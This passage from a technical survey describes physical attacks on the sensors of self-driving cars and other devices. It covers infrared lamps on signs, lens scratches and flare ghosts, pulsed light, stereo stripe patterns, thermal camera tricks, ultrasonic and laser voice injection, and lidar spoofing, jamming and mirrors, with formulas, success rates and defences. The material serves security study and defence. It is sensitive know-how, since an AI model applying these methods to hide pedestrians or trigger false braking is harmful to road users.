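where $c$ is the red, green or blue channel, $\mathrm{VIS}_c$ is its value without the lamp, and $\mathrm{VIS}_r$ is the red value without the lamp. The factor $\rho_c$ is largest for red. It shrinks as the surroundings get brighter, because the lamp's power stays the same.

To position the squares, the attacker's software moves some at random, keeps the change if the classifier's scores shift in the right direction, and repeats. The attacker needs the scores but not the classifier's parameters. The search also uses EOT to account for varying distance, angle and brightness, as well as motion blur and small errors in aiming the lamp.

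In physical tests, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. Daylight makes it harder. In simulation, hiding a sign from the detector Faster R-CNN took an average of about 5 tries in near-darkness (10 lux) but 596 at 5,000 lux.

This attack works because the camera records light that people can't see, and the classifier misreads a sign that a person would still recognise in the picture. A camera maker could block the attack with a filter, but this would make the camera somewhat worse at night vision. A company that can't change the camera could use software to detect the attack's patterns. Zimmer and colleagues built such a detector, with an F1 score of up to 99%. The F1 score penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

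### Stickers, scratches and films on the lens

In 2019, the paper *Adversarial camera stickers* showed that a translucent printed sticker on the lens can fool a classifier. The lens surface is too close to be in focus, so the pattern appears as a blur in every picture. Anyone who inspects the lens can find the sticker.

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, used lens scratches that look like ordinary wear. A scratch has little effect until a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through it and scatters into a long streak across the picture. The attacker chooses only the angle and position of each of two scratches, four numbers in all. Each streak is centred on the point of the scratch's line closest to the light in the picture, so a streak from a car's headlight follows the car.

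The attack targets models that estimate distance from a single picture. One picture doesn't contain enough information to determine distance, so these models rely on learned cues, such as an object's outline and where it meets the road. A streak across the object disturbs those cues. On 33 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, simulated scratches made cars appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away.

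He and colleagues also mounted two cameras one above the other and engraved scratches into the protective cover of only one. The two cameras' distance estimates differed by much more than the normal fluctuation. The team had no independent measurement of the true distance, so they could measure how far the scratches shifted the estimate but not its error.

The attacker needs access to the camera only once to scratch it, for example while the car is parked, but can't adjust the scratches afterwards. They work on new roads and new cars only if the target appears in roughly the same part of the picture as in the scenes used to design them and there is a suitable light source. Headlights at night are more reliable than reflections by day.

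Accidents can also damage a camera's view. *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2026) tested detectors on pictures with simulated broken glass and found that the glass did not significantly change the pictures' overall statistics. A system that looks only for statistically unusual pictures might therefore miss such damage.

At the VehicleSec conference in August 2026, Calipari and colleagues presented films that shift a sensor's view. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes the method as placing a special tape over a camera or lidar, both of which people can reach from outside the car. Even a small shift can matter because the car's software maps each pixel to a fixed direction. If a film turned the view by two degrees, an object 50 metres away would appear about 1.7 metres to one side of its true position. The car would then misjudge where objects are,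 even if its classifier labelled them all correctly.

The car's owner can stop all three attacks by inspecting the lens and cleaning it or replacing its cover. Model developers can help against stickers and scratches, because a person can usually recognize a scene despite a blur or a streak, and a better model might too. A shifted picture looks normal, so to detect the shift the car would have to compare the picture with another source, such as a second camera's picture.

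### Light into the lens

*GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) uses a projector and lens flare to make a false sign appear on top of a real one in a camera's image. Without flare, the projector would have to stand in front of the real sign to line up with it, and would block the view. When a bright light hits a lens, a little of it bounces between the glass surfaces and reaches the sensor in the wrong place, creating spots called ghosts. These are normally plain patches of colour, but a projector can send a pattern into one.

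The attacker can predict where a ghost will appear. If $A$ is the position of the light source in the picture and $O$ the centre of the picture, the ghost is at

$$G = O - \frac{A - O}{r},$$

where $r$ is a constant for each ghost of a given lens. With $r = 2$, for instance, a projector 400 pixels to the left of the centre produces a ghost 200 pixels to the right of it. The projector may even be outside the picture.

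The pattern gets coarser with distance because a projector's beam spreads out. At distance $d$, the projected image has width $W = d / R$, where the throw ratio $R$ describes how narrow the beam is. Its height is $qW$, where $q$ depends only on the shape of the image, so its area is $qW^2$. The lens catches only a small, fixed area $S_f$ of this image. If the projector has $P_O$ pixels, the number that end up in the ghost is

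$$P_f = P_O \cdot \frac{S_f}{q W^2}.$$

Doubling the distance spreads the same pixels over four times the area, so the ghost gets half as many along each side. A pattern of 32 by 32 pixels at one metre becomes 16 by 16 at two metres and 8 by 8 at four. Man and colleagues used even coarser patterns than this at three metres and beyond.

The simpler attack projected a picture of a traffic sign, shrunk to the available size. The table shows how often a traffic-sign classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. "Created" means the ghost appeared against a blackboard, and "altered" means it covered a real printed sign.

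| Distance | Pattern | Created, image file | Created, real camera | Altered, real camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 98% | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 98% | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 80% | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 36% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 14% | 10% | 0% |

The large gap between the file and the camera at short distances comes from the physical channel, so Man and colleagues built a model of it. For a pixel $x$ of the real scene and a projected colour $\delta$, the camera records

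$$y = \gamma \left( \rho\, I\, H \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert} + x \right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{I_{env}}{I + I_{env}}.$$

$I$ is the strength of the projector's light at the camera, and $I_{env}$ is the strength of the ambient light. The matrix $H$ describes how the projector and camera distort colours, and $\rho$ is how much of the light ends up in the ghost. The team measured both $H$ and $\rho$. The factor $\gamma$ accounts for automatic exposure, which darkens the whole picture when the projector brightens it.

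The camera's reaction to projected light helps the attacker because it dims the real sign, while the projected light itself can only add brightness. Man and colleagues found that the projector's light must be about 4/3 as strong as the surrounding light for the attack to be fully reliable. At that ratio, $\gamma = 3/7$, so the real sign appears at 43% of its normal brightness.

The stronger attack put this model in front of the classifier and optimised the pattern through both. It required access to the classifier's parameters, but not knowledge of the camera's internal design. In simulation, the attack created the desired sign every time at every distance. With a real camera indoors, its success rate fell only slightly as distance increased.

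The two attacks have different results on the human test. Someone shown a ghost with a recognisable stop sign would also believe there was a sign, so the failure is in the camera. But a pattern of 2 by 2 pixels is just four coloured squares, so a classifier that takes it for a traffic sign has failed too.

Outdoors, at four metres, the stronger attack altered signs as intended in 51% of cases at dusk and 43% at night, but never at noon. The noon light was about 40,000 lux, eight times the brightest level in Zimmer and colleagues' simulations, so those simulations don't show that the infrared attack would work in full sun either. The ghost must also cover almost the entire sign in the picture, and if the car is moving, the attacker would have to track the camera precisely. Man and colleagues kept the camera still and cropped the pictures to the ghost themselves, so their success rates don't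 account for cases in which a detector would miss it.

Camera makers can reduce flare with a lens hood, but a hood narrows the field of view, and Man and colleagues knew of no lens that avoids flare entirely. Developers could train classifiers to reject coarse patterns, which would mainly affect attacks from further away.

### Flickering light and the timing of exposures

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. If a lamp flickers during the exposure, some rows record the scene with the lamp on and others with it off. Suppose a camera starts each row 20 microseconds after the last. A lamp that is on for one millisecond and off for the next looks steady to people, but it produces alternating bright and dark bands in the picture, each 50 rows high.

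The bands are sharp only if each row's exposure is short. If each row collects light for two milliseconds, every row receives the lamp's light for exactly one millisecond, and the bands vanish. Cameras use longer exposures in dim conditions, which can weaken the attack.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used this effect to add stripes that mislead a model, to make objects disappear and to fake traffic-light signals. A person can often recognise an object behind a few stripes, and in those cases the attack exploits the classifier as well as the camera. A camera that exposes all rows at once doesn't produce stripes.

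Domeke and colleagues attacked a different feature, high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. A single exposure often can't capture both a bright sky and a dark doorway, so many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them. This works only if the light stays roughly constant between exposures. The team aimed a pulsed lamp at the camera to violate that assumption. The extra light in exposure $b$ is

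$$Q_b = E \int_{W_b} p(t)\, dt,$$

where $E$ is the strength of the lamp at the camera, $W_b$ is the period during which the exposure lasts, and $p(t)$ is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Consider exposures of 50 and 0.8 milliseconds and a lamp that is on for one millisecond in every ten. The long exposure catches the lamp for a tenth of its duration. The short one may miss it completely or catch it the whole time. The camera then has to merge pictures that disagree about how bright the scene is.

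The effect of a pulsed lamp on an HDR camera depends on the camera's software, which the researchers couldn't inspect. Compared with a steady lamp of similar brightness, the pulsed lamp made half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera at least 80% darker. Four other HDR cameras showed no such darkening in this comparison, and three of them produced much brighter pictures.

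These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because the steady lamp lit an almost dark room. The Wyze camera's median brightness value was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with the steady lamp and 9.0 with the pulsed one, so the pulsed lamp left the picture slightly darker than no lamp did. Still, the camera treated the scene as too dark and switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulsed lamp, and in none of the control trials.

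The team also tested a camera without HDR. Under the pulsed lamp, 27% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under the steady one, but only 1% were at least 80% darker. Pulsed light evidently disturbs ordinary cameras too, and only the most extreme darkening suggests that merging exposures is the cause.

The attack also depends on darkness. In a simulation with the lamp four metres away, the attack reduced the picture's brightness by 55% at night but changed it by only about 2% during the day. In an outdoor test with the lamp three metres in front of a parked car, the part of the picture showing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames.

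Domeke and colleagues proposed a defence that discards any exposure that doesn't fit the others before merging the rest. In a simulation with three exposures, this caught the corrupted one in all 756 cases and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. But the simulation corrupted only the long exposure, which made the task easier. The defence also has to run inside the camera. Most commercial cameras output only the merged picture, so a company that buys one and adds a classifier can't apply the defence.

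### Repeating stripes and stereo cameras

Sometimes the camera records a scene correctly and the error arises only when software calculates distances from the picture. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted sideways. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the distance is

$$Z = \frac{f B}{d},$$

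where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the two lenses and $d$ the shift, called the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

The software has to find the matching point along one row of the other picture, and a repeating pattern offers several candidates. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

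$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns),$$

where $C$ measures how badly a point $x$ matches at disparity $d$, $s$ is the width of one repetition, and $n$ is any whole number. If stripes in the example repeat every four pixels, a disparity of 8 or 16 fits as well as the correct 12. The software may then place the object at 15 metres or at 7.5. An error of four pixels adds 5 metres in one direction but removes only 2.5 in the other. Errors also grow quickly with distance, because Gammelli and colleagues note that depth resolution worsens with the square of the distance.

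Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. On one commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They attribute the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two pictures, which can influence the match the software picks. They also found the weakness in neural networks that estimate depth from stereo pictures.

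An attacker can mislead a camera-based system without access to the camera. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. Half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program. Bystanders can see the pattern. A striped fence could also cause the same error without an attacker.

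*DepthVanish* had found simple repetition much less effective. In its test, a small patch filled with a repeating pattern shifted a depth model's estimate only from the correct 7 metres to 7.1. It concluded that small patches need a more elaborate structure, with optimised gaps between the repetitions. University of Florida researchers say that a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it well. Both findings may be right, since how well stripes work depends on their width, the depth model and the camera's calibration.

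Lamps can also cause wrong matches. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack with two bright lights. The software matches one light in the left picture with the other light in the right picture, and reports a single nearby object that isn't there. In the earlier example, a false disparity of 40 pixels would put this object three metres away. Moving the lights changes the reported distance.

None of these attacks needs to fool a classifier. A person would see nothing wrong with either picture except some stripes or glare, and a classifier might correctly label the vehicle while the depth software puts it in the wrong place. Bhupathiraju and colleagues therefore changed the depth software to detect ambiguous matches from their similarity scores and suppress the false distances. Neural networks that estimate depth need a change to the model itself. In both cases, whoever supplies the depth estimate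 has to make the fix.

### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras measure the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Its wavelengths are much longer than those of the near-infrared lamp aimed at traffic signs. Some makers of self-driving cars use thermal cameras to find pedestrians in darkness or fog. Earlier attacks fooled the detector with hot or cold patches on clothing. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead reports three weaknesses in how the cameras themselves produce a picture.

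The most damaging one hides pedestrians. A thermal camera measures thousands of levels of radiation but has to reduce them to 256 levels of brightness. It normally adjusts the contrast to preserve detail. In scenes with many different temperatures, this adjustment can stop working, and the camera simply stretches the range between the coldest and hottest points:

$$I_{eq} = \alpha \cdot \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}} \cdot 255,$$

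where $\alpha$ is a constant for the camera. Suppose that the coldest point measures 0, a pedestrian 300 and the hottest point 400. With $\alpha = 1$, the pedestrian gets a brightness of 191. If an attacker adds a lamp that measures 4,000, the pedestrian's brightness drops to 19, even though their temperature hasn't changed.

In the laboratory, a heat lamp reduced a pedestrian's brightness by 91% from two metres away and by 50% from 20 metres, regardless of where in the picture the pedestrian stood. The contrast adjustment also fails often without an attack. At a typical setting, between 19% and 61% of the images in three public datasets met the condition for failure.

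Another weakness of thermal cameras can cause a classifier to detect pedestrians who aren't there. Thermal sensors drift as their temperature changes, so every few minutes the camera estimates each pixel's error and subtracts it from later pictures. If a hot object is in view during this calibration, the camera counts part of its heat as sensor error. After the object is gone, the camera keeps subtracting that heat, which leaves a dark shape in its pictures until the next calibration. An attacker could place a person-shaped heat source next to a traffic light, and a car whose camera calibrated while stopped there might detect a pedestrian after driving on.

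Thermal cameras also produce ghosts in the lens. The ghosts' positions follow the formula from *GhostImage* with $r = 1$, so each ghost appears exactly opposite its heat source. The ghost keeps the source's shape, so an attacker can produce a human outline without a projector. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that flare in ordinary cameras can't preserve such shapes, although Man and colleagues had projected a stop sign into a ghost that a detector recognised.

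In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attack made detectors miss up to 100% of pedestrians, and it succeeded up to 91% of the time in making them report false obstacles. The attacker must place the heat source by the road or on a vehicle ahead and know how the camera processes its images, but doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Passers-by can't see the radiation and, according to the researchers, wouldn't feel the heat from more than about four feet away.

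A person looking at the thermal picture would also have trouble finding the pedestrian, so the weakness is mainly in the camera. Training can help a little. One detector's accuracy fell more gradually than the others' as the lamp got hotter, and the team suspects this was because its training had included more variation in contrast. The team's remedies work on the signal before it reaches the detector. The hidden-pedestrian attack had reduced average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy, by 50%, and the correction limited the loss to 4%. In outdoor tests, the remedies also removed all the false shapes caused by calibration and lens ghosts.

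## False measurements in lidar, microphones and other sensors

A heat lamp that hides a pedestrian from a thermal camera corrupts the image before any classifier receives it. Microphones, motion sensors and lidars have similar weaknesses. Signal injection means sending energy into a sensor to make it produce a false measurement. It is also called spoofing when the attacker chooses what that measurement will be.

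### Why a measurement cannot be authenticated

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) argue in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that cryptography can protect a measurement only after the sensor has digitized it. A camera can attach a digital signature to each picture, and a car's computer can then check that the picture came from that camera and that nobody changed it on the way. But the signature can't show where the light in the picture came from, because signing requires a secret key and a pedestrian who reflects light into the lens doesn't have one.

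Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, express the problem as a formula. If $S$ is the real signal and $S'$ the attacker's, the first stage of the sensor produces

$$S_{out} = k \, f(S + S'),$$

where $k$ is a constant and $f$ depends on the type of sensor. A real signal of 5 gives the same output as a real signal of 3 to which an attacker has added 2. No calculation on that output alone can tell the two cases apart.

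Some gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration, digitise their readings inside a sealed chip, so an attacker can't reach the wires inside. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that sound can still falsify these sensors' readings.

A false signal may leave traces or contradict other sensors, so a system can sometimes detect an attack even though it can't prove that a genuine measurement is genuine. A sensor that sends out its own signal, such as a lidar, can also vary that signal unpredictably and reject echoes that don't match. Ordinary cameras and microphones only receive signals, so they can't use this defense. Barua and Al Faruque note that other researchers bypassed an early version of it, PyCRA, with a low-cost circuit. Many newer lidars have related features.

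### In-band and out-of-band signals

An in-band signal is of the kind and frequency that the sensor is meant to measure, such as a laser pulse at a lidar's own wavelength. An out-of-band signal is one the sensor isn't meant to measure but reacts to anyway. Xiao and colleagues divide out-of-band signals into two groups. Out-of-range signals are of the right kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone. Cross-field signals are of a different kind, such as light reaching a microphone.

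Some manipulations near a sensor, such as holding a flame to a temperature sensor, are not signal injection. The flame really heats the sensor, so the sensor reports the temperature correctly.

Out-of-band attacks work because sensor parts respond to signals their designers did not intend them to pick up. A gyroscope contains a tiny moving structure, and sound at its resonant frequency can shake it enough to produce a false reading. Any wire acts as an antenna, most efficiently when it is about a quarter as long as the radio wave, so a 10-centimetre wire picks up signals near 750 megahertz particularly well. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which weak radio signals caused false readings in heart implants, which then withheld pacing or delivered shocks.

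The same sensor can be vulnerable to both in-band and out-of-band attacks. Most attacks on lidars use laser pulses, which are in-band, but *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used electromagnetic interference. It disturbed the circuit that receives the laser light, the lidar's internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam.

### Inaudible voice commands

A microphone's membrane also moves in response to ultrasound, which people can't hear. A perfect amplifier would pass this movement on at the same high frequency, and a filter would then remove it. Real amplifiers are slightly nonlinear, so their output also contains a small amount of the input squared:

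$$v_{out} = a_1 v + a_2 v^2.$$

Squaring creates new frequencies. If the input contains tones of 30 and 31 kilohertz, the squared part contains a tone at their difference, 1 kilohertz, which is well within the range of speech. To send a whole command, the attacker uses its waveform $m(t)$ to vary the strength of a single ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$:

$$v = \big(1 + m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t), \qquad v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + m(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}m(t)^2 + \text{ultrasonic terms}.$$

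The filter removes the ultrasonic terms but leaves the command $m(t)$, which is now at frequencies that a microphone is supposed to record. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}m(t)^2$ also remains, as a slight distortion that might help a defender recognise an injected command.

The squared term also makes it harder to attack from a distance. If the ultrasound reaching the microphone is half as strong, the recovered command is only a quarter as strong.

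A laser can produce the same result without relying on a nonlinear amplifier. The attacker aims the beam at the microphone and varies its brightness to match the waveform of a spoken command. The light causes slight heating, which moves the membrane, and the microphone converts this movement into a voltage as it would for sound. The light also passes through a closed window, which would block ultrasound.

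Xiao and colleagues compared the practicality of published out-of-band attacks:

| Attack | Longest range shown | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound on microphones | About 20 m | Longer range needs bulkier equipment, and strong ultrasound can produce audible sound |
| Laser light on microphones | 25 m | The beam has to stay on the microphone, which usually takes a tripod |
| Sound on motion sensors | 7.7 m | The attacker must know the resonant frequency and usually needs an audio amplifier |
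| Radio waves on sensor circuits | Usually short, often 10 cm or less | The attacker must find the right frequency, and the equipment is usually expensive and bulky |

These ranges are the best that any team achieved, and Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack. A command that reaches the microphone may also fail, because some voice assistants check who is speaking, and a replayed command sent by ultrasound can't easily pass that check.

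### How false pulses add points

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and times its echo. If the echo returns after time $t$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Each nanosecond of delay therefore adds 15 centimetres. The echo from a wall 20 metres away takes about 133 nanoseconds. If a stronger pulse from an attacker's laser arrives after 67 nanoseconds, the lidar may report a point 10 metres away instead. It assigns the point to the direction in which it was measuring at that moment, so an attacker who times the pulses correctly can build up the outline of a wall or a car from one spot.

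In the earliest attack, from 2015, the attacker received the lidar's pulses and sent them back. The attacker can't reply until a pulse arrives, so a false object can't appear closer than the attacker's device. To make it appear closer, the attacker has to predict the lidar's next pulse and fire before it arrives. Older lidars fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can calculate when the next ones will come.

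In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested spoofing attacks on nine lidars. Almost all earlier studies had used the same 2016 model, the VLP-16. On this model, the team injected more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees, in the shape of a car, a person or text. The points were off by about 10 centimetres within one scan and 35 centimetres from one scan to the next, the latter equivalent to a timing error of 2.3 nanoseconds.

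The VLP-16 was also the only lidar into which the team could inject a shape of its choice. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. All the newer models had features that made their pulses unpredictable.

### How rapid pulses remove points

*You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that makes a real object disappear by placing false echoes very close to the lidar. Many lidars discard anything below a minimum distance because they can't measure it accurately, and the real points are lost along with the false ones. This attack requires the same precise timing as injecting a shape.

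Sato and colleagues found a removal attack that doesn't have to be synchronised with the lidar. A lidar with a range of 150 metres has to wait one microsecond for each echo. If an attacker sends pulses less than a microsecond apart, at least one arrives during every wait. If that pulse is stronger than the real echo, the lidar reports a distance that depends on when the pulse arrived. This scatters the points that made up a pedestrian at random distances. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes what remains as nearly random noise, from which software can't recover the original scene.

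### Random timing and marked pulses

Manufacturers introduced two features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, and both also hinder attackers. One of them, timing randomisation, makes the lidar fire at slightly irregular moments. If a pulse leaves 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker expected, the false point is 15 metres out of place, so the attacker can't form a recognisable car. The attacker can still inject scattered false points. Sato and colleagues injected only 28 on one newer model but more than 19,000 on another. An attacker can also still use rapid pulses to remove objects from the lidar's data, because that attack doesn't depend on when the lidar fires.

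Pulse marking, or fingerprinting, goes further. The lidar sends two pulses separated by an interval that changes from one measurement to the next, and accepts only echoes with the same interval. In the team's first tests, rapid pulses got past this check only about 2% of the time. They can do so by chance when two of them happen to be the right distance apart. If the lidar tolerates an error of $T_\alpha$ and the attacker sends a pulse every $T_A$, the ideal success rate is

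$$\min\left(1, \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right).$$

The attack works 5% of the time with a tolerance of 50 nanoseconds and a pulse every 1,000 nanoseconds, and it always works with a pulse every 50 nanoseconds. But firing that fast overheats the laser, and its pulses become too weak to override the real echoes.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid the heat problem. The device fires fast only while the lidar is scanning the object that the attacker wants to hide, so the laser can stay idle about 97% of the time. Indoors, this removed at least 96% of the points in the attacked area on two lidars with pulse marking.

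The team also attacked a moving car on a private road, using a roadside device that tracked the car's lidar from up to 110 metres away. They assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. The table shows how often the attack hid a pedestrian from a detector while the car travelled at 60 km/h, and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar without marking: hidden under attack | Found without attack | Lidar with marking: hidden under attack | Found without attack |
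|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |

The result for the lidar without marking is strong, especially as the car needs 20 metres to brake from that speed, not counting reaction time. The evidence for the marked lidar is weaker because, at 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a success rate of 50% doesn't show that the attack had any effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their device sometimes failing to detect the lidar's pulses, which it needs to time the bursts.

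More complicated marks would be harder to match, but extra pulses increase the laser's total power, which could make it unsafe for eyes. Dividing the same power among more pulses would shorten the lidar's range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, avoid extra pulses by also varying the relative strength of the two. The lidar accepts a pair only if both the measured interval $\Delta\hat{t}$ and the measured strength ratio $\hat{r}$ are close to the values it sent:

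$$|\Delta\hat{t} - \Delta t| \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |\hat{r} - r| \le \epsilon.$$

Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same in a real echo. An attacker's rapid pulses may match the interval by chance but are unlikely to match the ratio as well.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, this check preserved 73% of the points during an attack, compared with none without it. The researchers haven't yet shown the check working in real time, because they scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. They also didn't compare it with marking by interval alone, so the test doesn't show how much the strength ratio adds. They acknowledge that the lidar would need other defences against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses.

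### Mirrors and compromised sensors

A mirror relays a lidar's pulses without any electronics. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors, costing about $60 in total, to create false obstacles and hide real ones. When a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns the same way, the lidar reports the distance

$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS},$$

which adds the stretch between lidar and mirror, $d_{LM}$, to the stretch between mirror and object, $d_{MS}$. The lidar's software assumes that light travels in a straight line. With a mirror 8 metres away and a wall 5 metres from the mirror, it reports part of a wall 13 metres away, behind the mirror. An attacker could also angle a mirror at a junction so that the car detects its own side as an obstacle in its path.

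To hide a traffic cone, the attacker places a mirror in front of it, tilted so that the lidar's pulses bounce towards the sky or the ground. The lidar then detects neither the cone nor the mirror. Yahia and colleagues tested the attacks outdoors on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving program, and found that false obstacles could trigger emergency braking. The attacker has to know roughly where the lidar will be, and a passer-by could notice the mirror.

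Pulse marking can't detect attacks that use mirrors, because a mark can show which device sent a pulse but not which path it took. A pulse that has bounced off a mirror came from the lidar itself, so it has the right interval and strength ratio.

An attacker could also compromise a sensor before its owner installs it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SenTrojan*, added small hidden circuits to 14 sensors and activated them with signals such as sound or light, with an average success rate above 95%. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, put malware in a lidar that adds or removes points when it receives a short code, sent by light from up to 300 feet (about 90 metres) away. This kind of attack is a boundary case, because the outside signal only switches on a fault that the attacker has already built in.

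### Injection and adversarial examples

Signal injection and adversarial examples can have the same result, such as a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, but they exploit different weaknesses. For cameras, a rough way to tell them apart is to show the picture to a person. A test for any sensor is to imagine replacing the model with a perfect one that always interprets its input correctly. An adversarial example would then fail, because it relies on a flaw in the model. But a perfect speech recogniser would still transcribe a command injected by ultrasound, because the recording contains those words. If rapid pulses have scattered the lidar points from a pedestrian, a perfect detector could at best report that part of the scan is unusable.

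A 2025 test by Sato and colleagues comes close to this thought experiment. They attacked a slow-moving vehicle whose lidar software detected objects by grouping nearby points together, without a neural network. The vehicle still drove into an inflatable car when the attack removed the car's points, and it stopped for a nonexistent wall when the attack added false points.

A false measurement can cause harm even in software that does not recognise objects. Many self-driving vehicles work out their position by matching lidar scans to a map or to earlier scans. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) looked for places where this matching depends on a few features in one direction, such as a single building beside an open space. Altering the measurements of those features caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, in three popular programs.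 They assumed that the vehicle relied on lidar alone for positioning. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), the team extended the attack to places with many features, such as city streets, by changing the pattern of injected measurements over time. They also showed that motion sensors can reveal the false movement.

By the same test, mirror attacks belong with false measurements, although Yahia and colleagues call theirs a form of physical adversarial example. Even a perfect model would place the wall behind the mirror, because the lidar's points are there. But mirror attacks aren't signal injection in the strict sense, because a mirror only redirects the lidar's own light.

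Some attacks need both a false measurement and a flaw in the model. In 2019, attackers could reliably inject only about 60 points into a lidar scan, whereas a real car close ahead produces about 2,000. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that injecting points without regard to the detector had limited effect, so it used optimisation to find an arrangement that the detector would mistake for an obstacle. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), this succeeded 75% of the time. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that the false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres in front of a vehicle running Baidu's Apollo software.

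This hybrid attack is an adversarial example delivered by signal injection. The 60 points are false measurements, but a perfect detector wouldn't mistake them for a car. The attacker has less freedom than someone who can edit the detector's input directly and place any number of points anywhere. A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented an attack that used up to 200 points and didn't require knowledge of the model's parameters. Detectors have to recognise distant or partly hidden cars from few points, which may be why such sparse patterns can fool them.

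Xiao and colleagues describe a general version of the hybrid method, in which the attacker optimises the injected signal and treats the sensor and classifier as one function. *GhostImage* did this with projected light by putting a model of the camera in front of the classifier.

An attacker who controls enough of the measurement doesn't need a flaw in the model. Sato and colleagues could inject 6,000 points into a VLP-16 scan, enough to form the full shape of a car, and even a perfect detector would report a car. A detector that rejects cars with too few points would stop the attacks of 2019 and 2020 but not this one. Random timing on newer lidars stops both kinds of attack, because the attacker can no longer choose where the points appear.

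## Stating the threat model

Random timing protects a lidar from an attacker who wants to make it detect a car that isn't there, but not from one who wants to hide a pedestrian. To judge whether the lidar is safe, an engineer therefore first needs a threat model, which Serban and colleagues define as an account of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They add that a clear threat model may still be a poor one, because the attacker it describes may not exist.

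For a classifier that gets its input from a sensor, a threat model should answer eight questions:

1. What does the attacker want to happen?
2. What do they know about the model, the sensor and the scene?
3. What can they touch, or reach with light, sound or radio?
4. When do they have to commit to a design?
5. How many tries do they get, and do they learn the result of each?
6. What has to go unnoticed, by whom and for how long?
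7. What does the attack cost, and what does the attacker risk if someone catches them?
8. What result counts as success?

The parts of a threat model depend on one another. An attacker who scratches a lens has to settle on the pattern early, and so needs to know more about the scene in advance. With a projector, the attacker can adjust the pattern during the attack but has to stay nearby and risk being caught.

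### What the NIST taxonomy covers

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The three goals are to make a system unavailable, to extract private information from it, and to make it give wrong results. The last is called an integrity violation, and fooling a road-sign classifier is an example.

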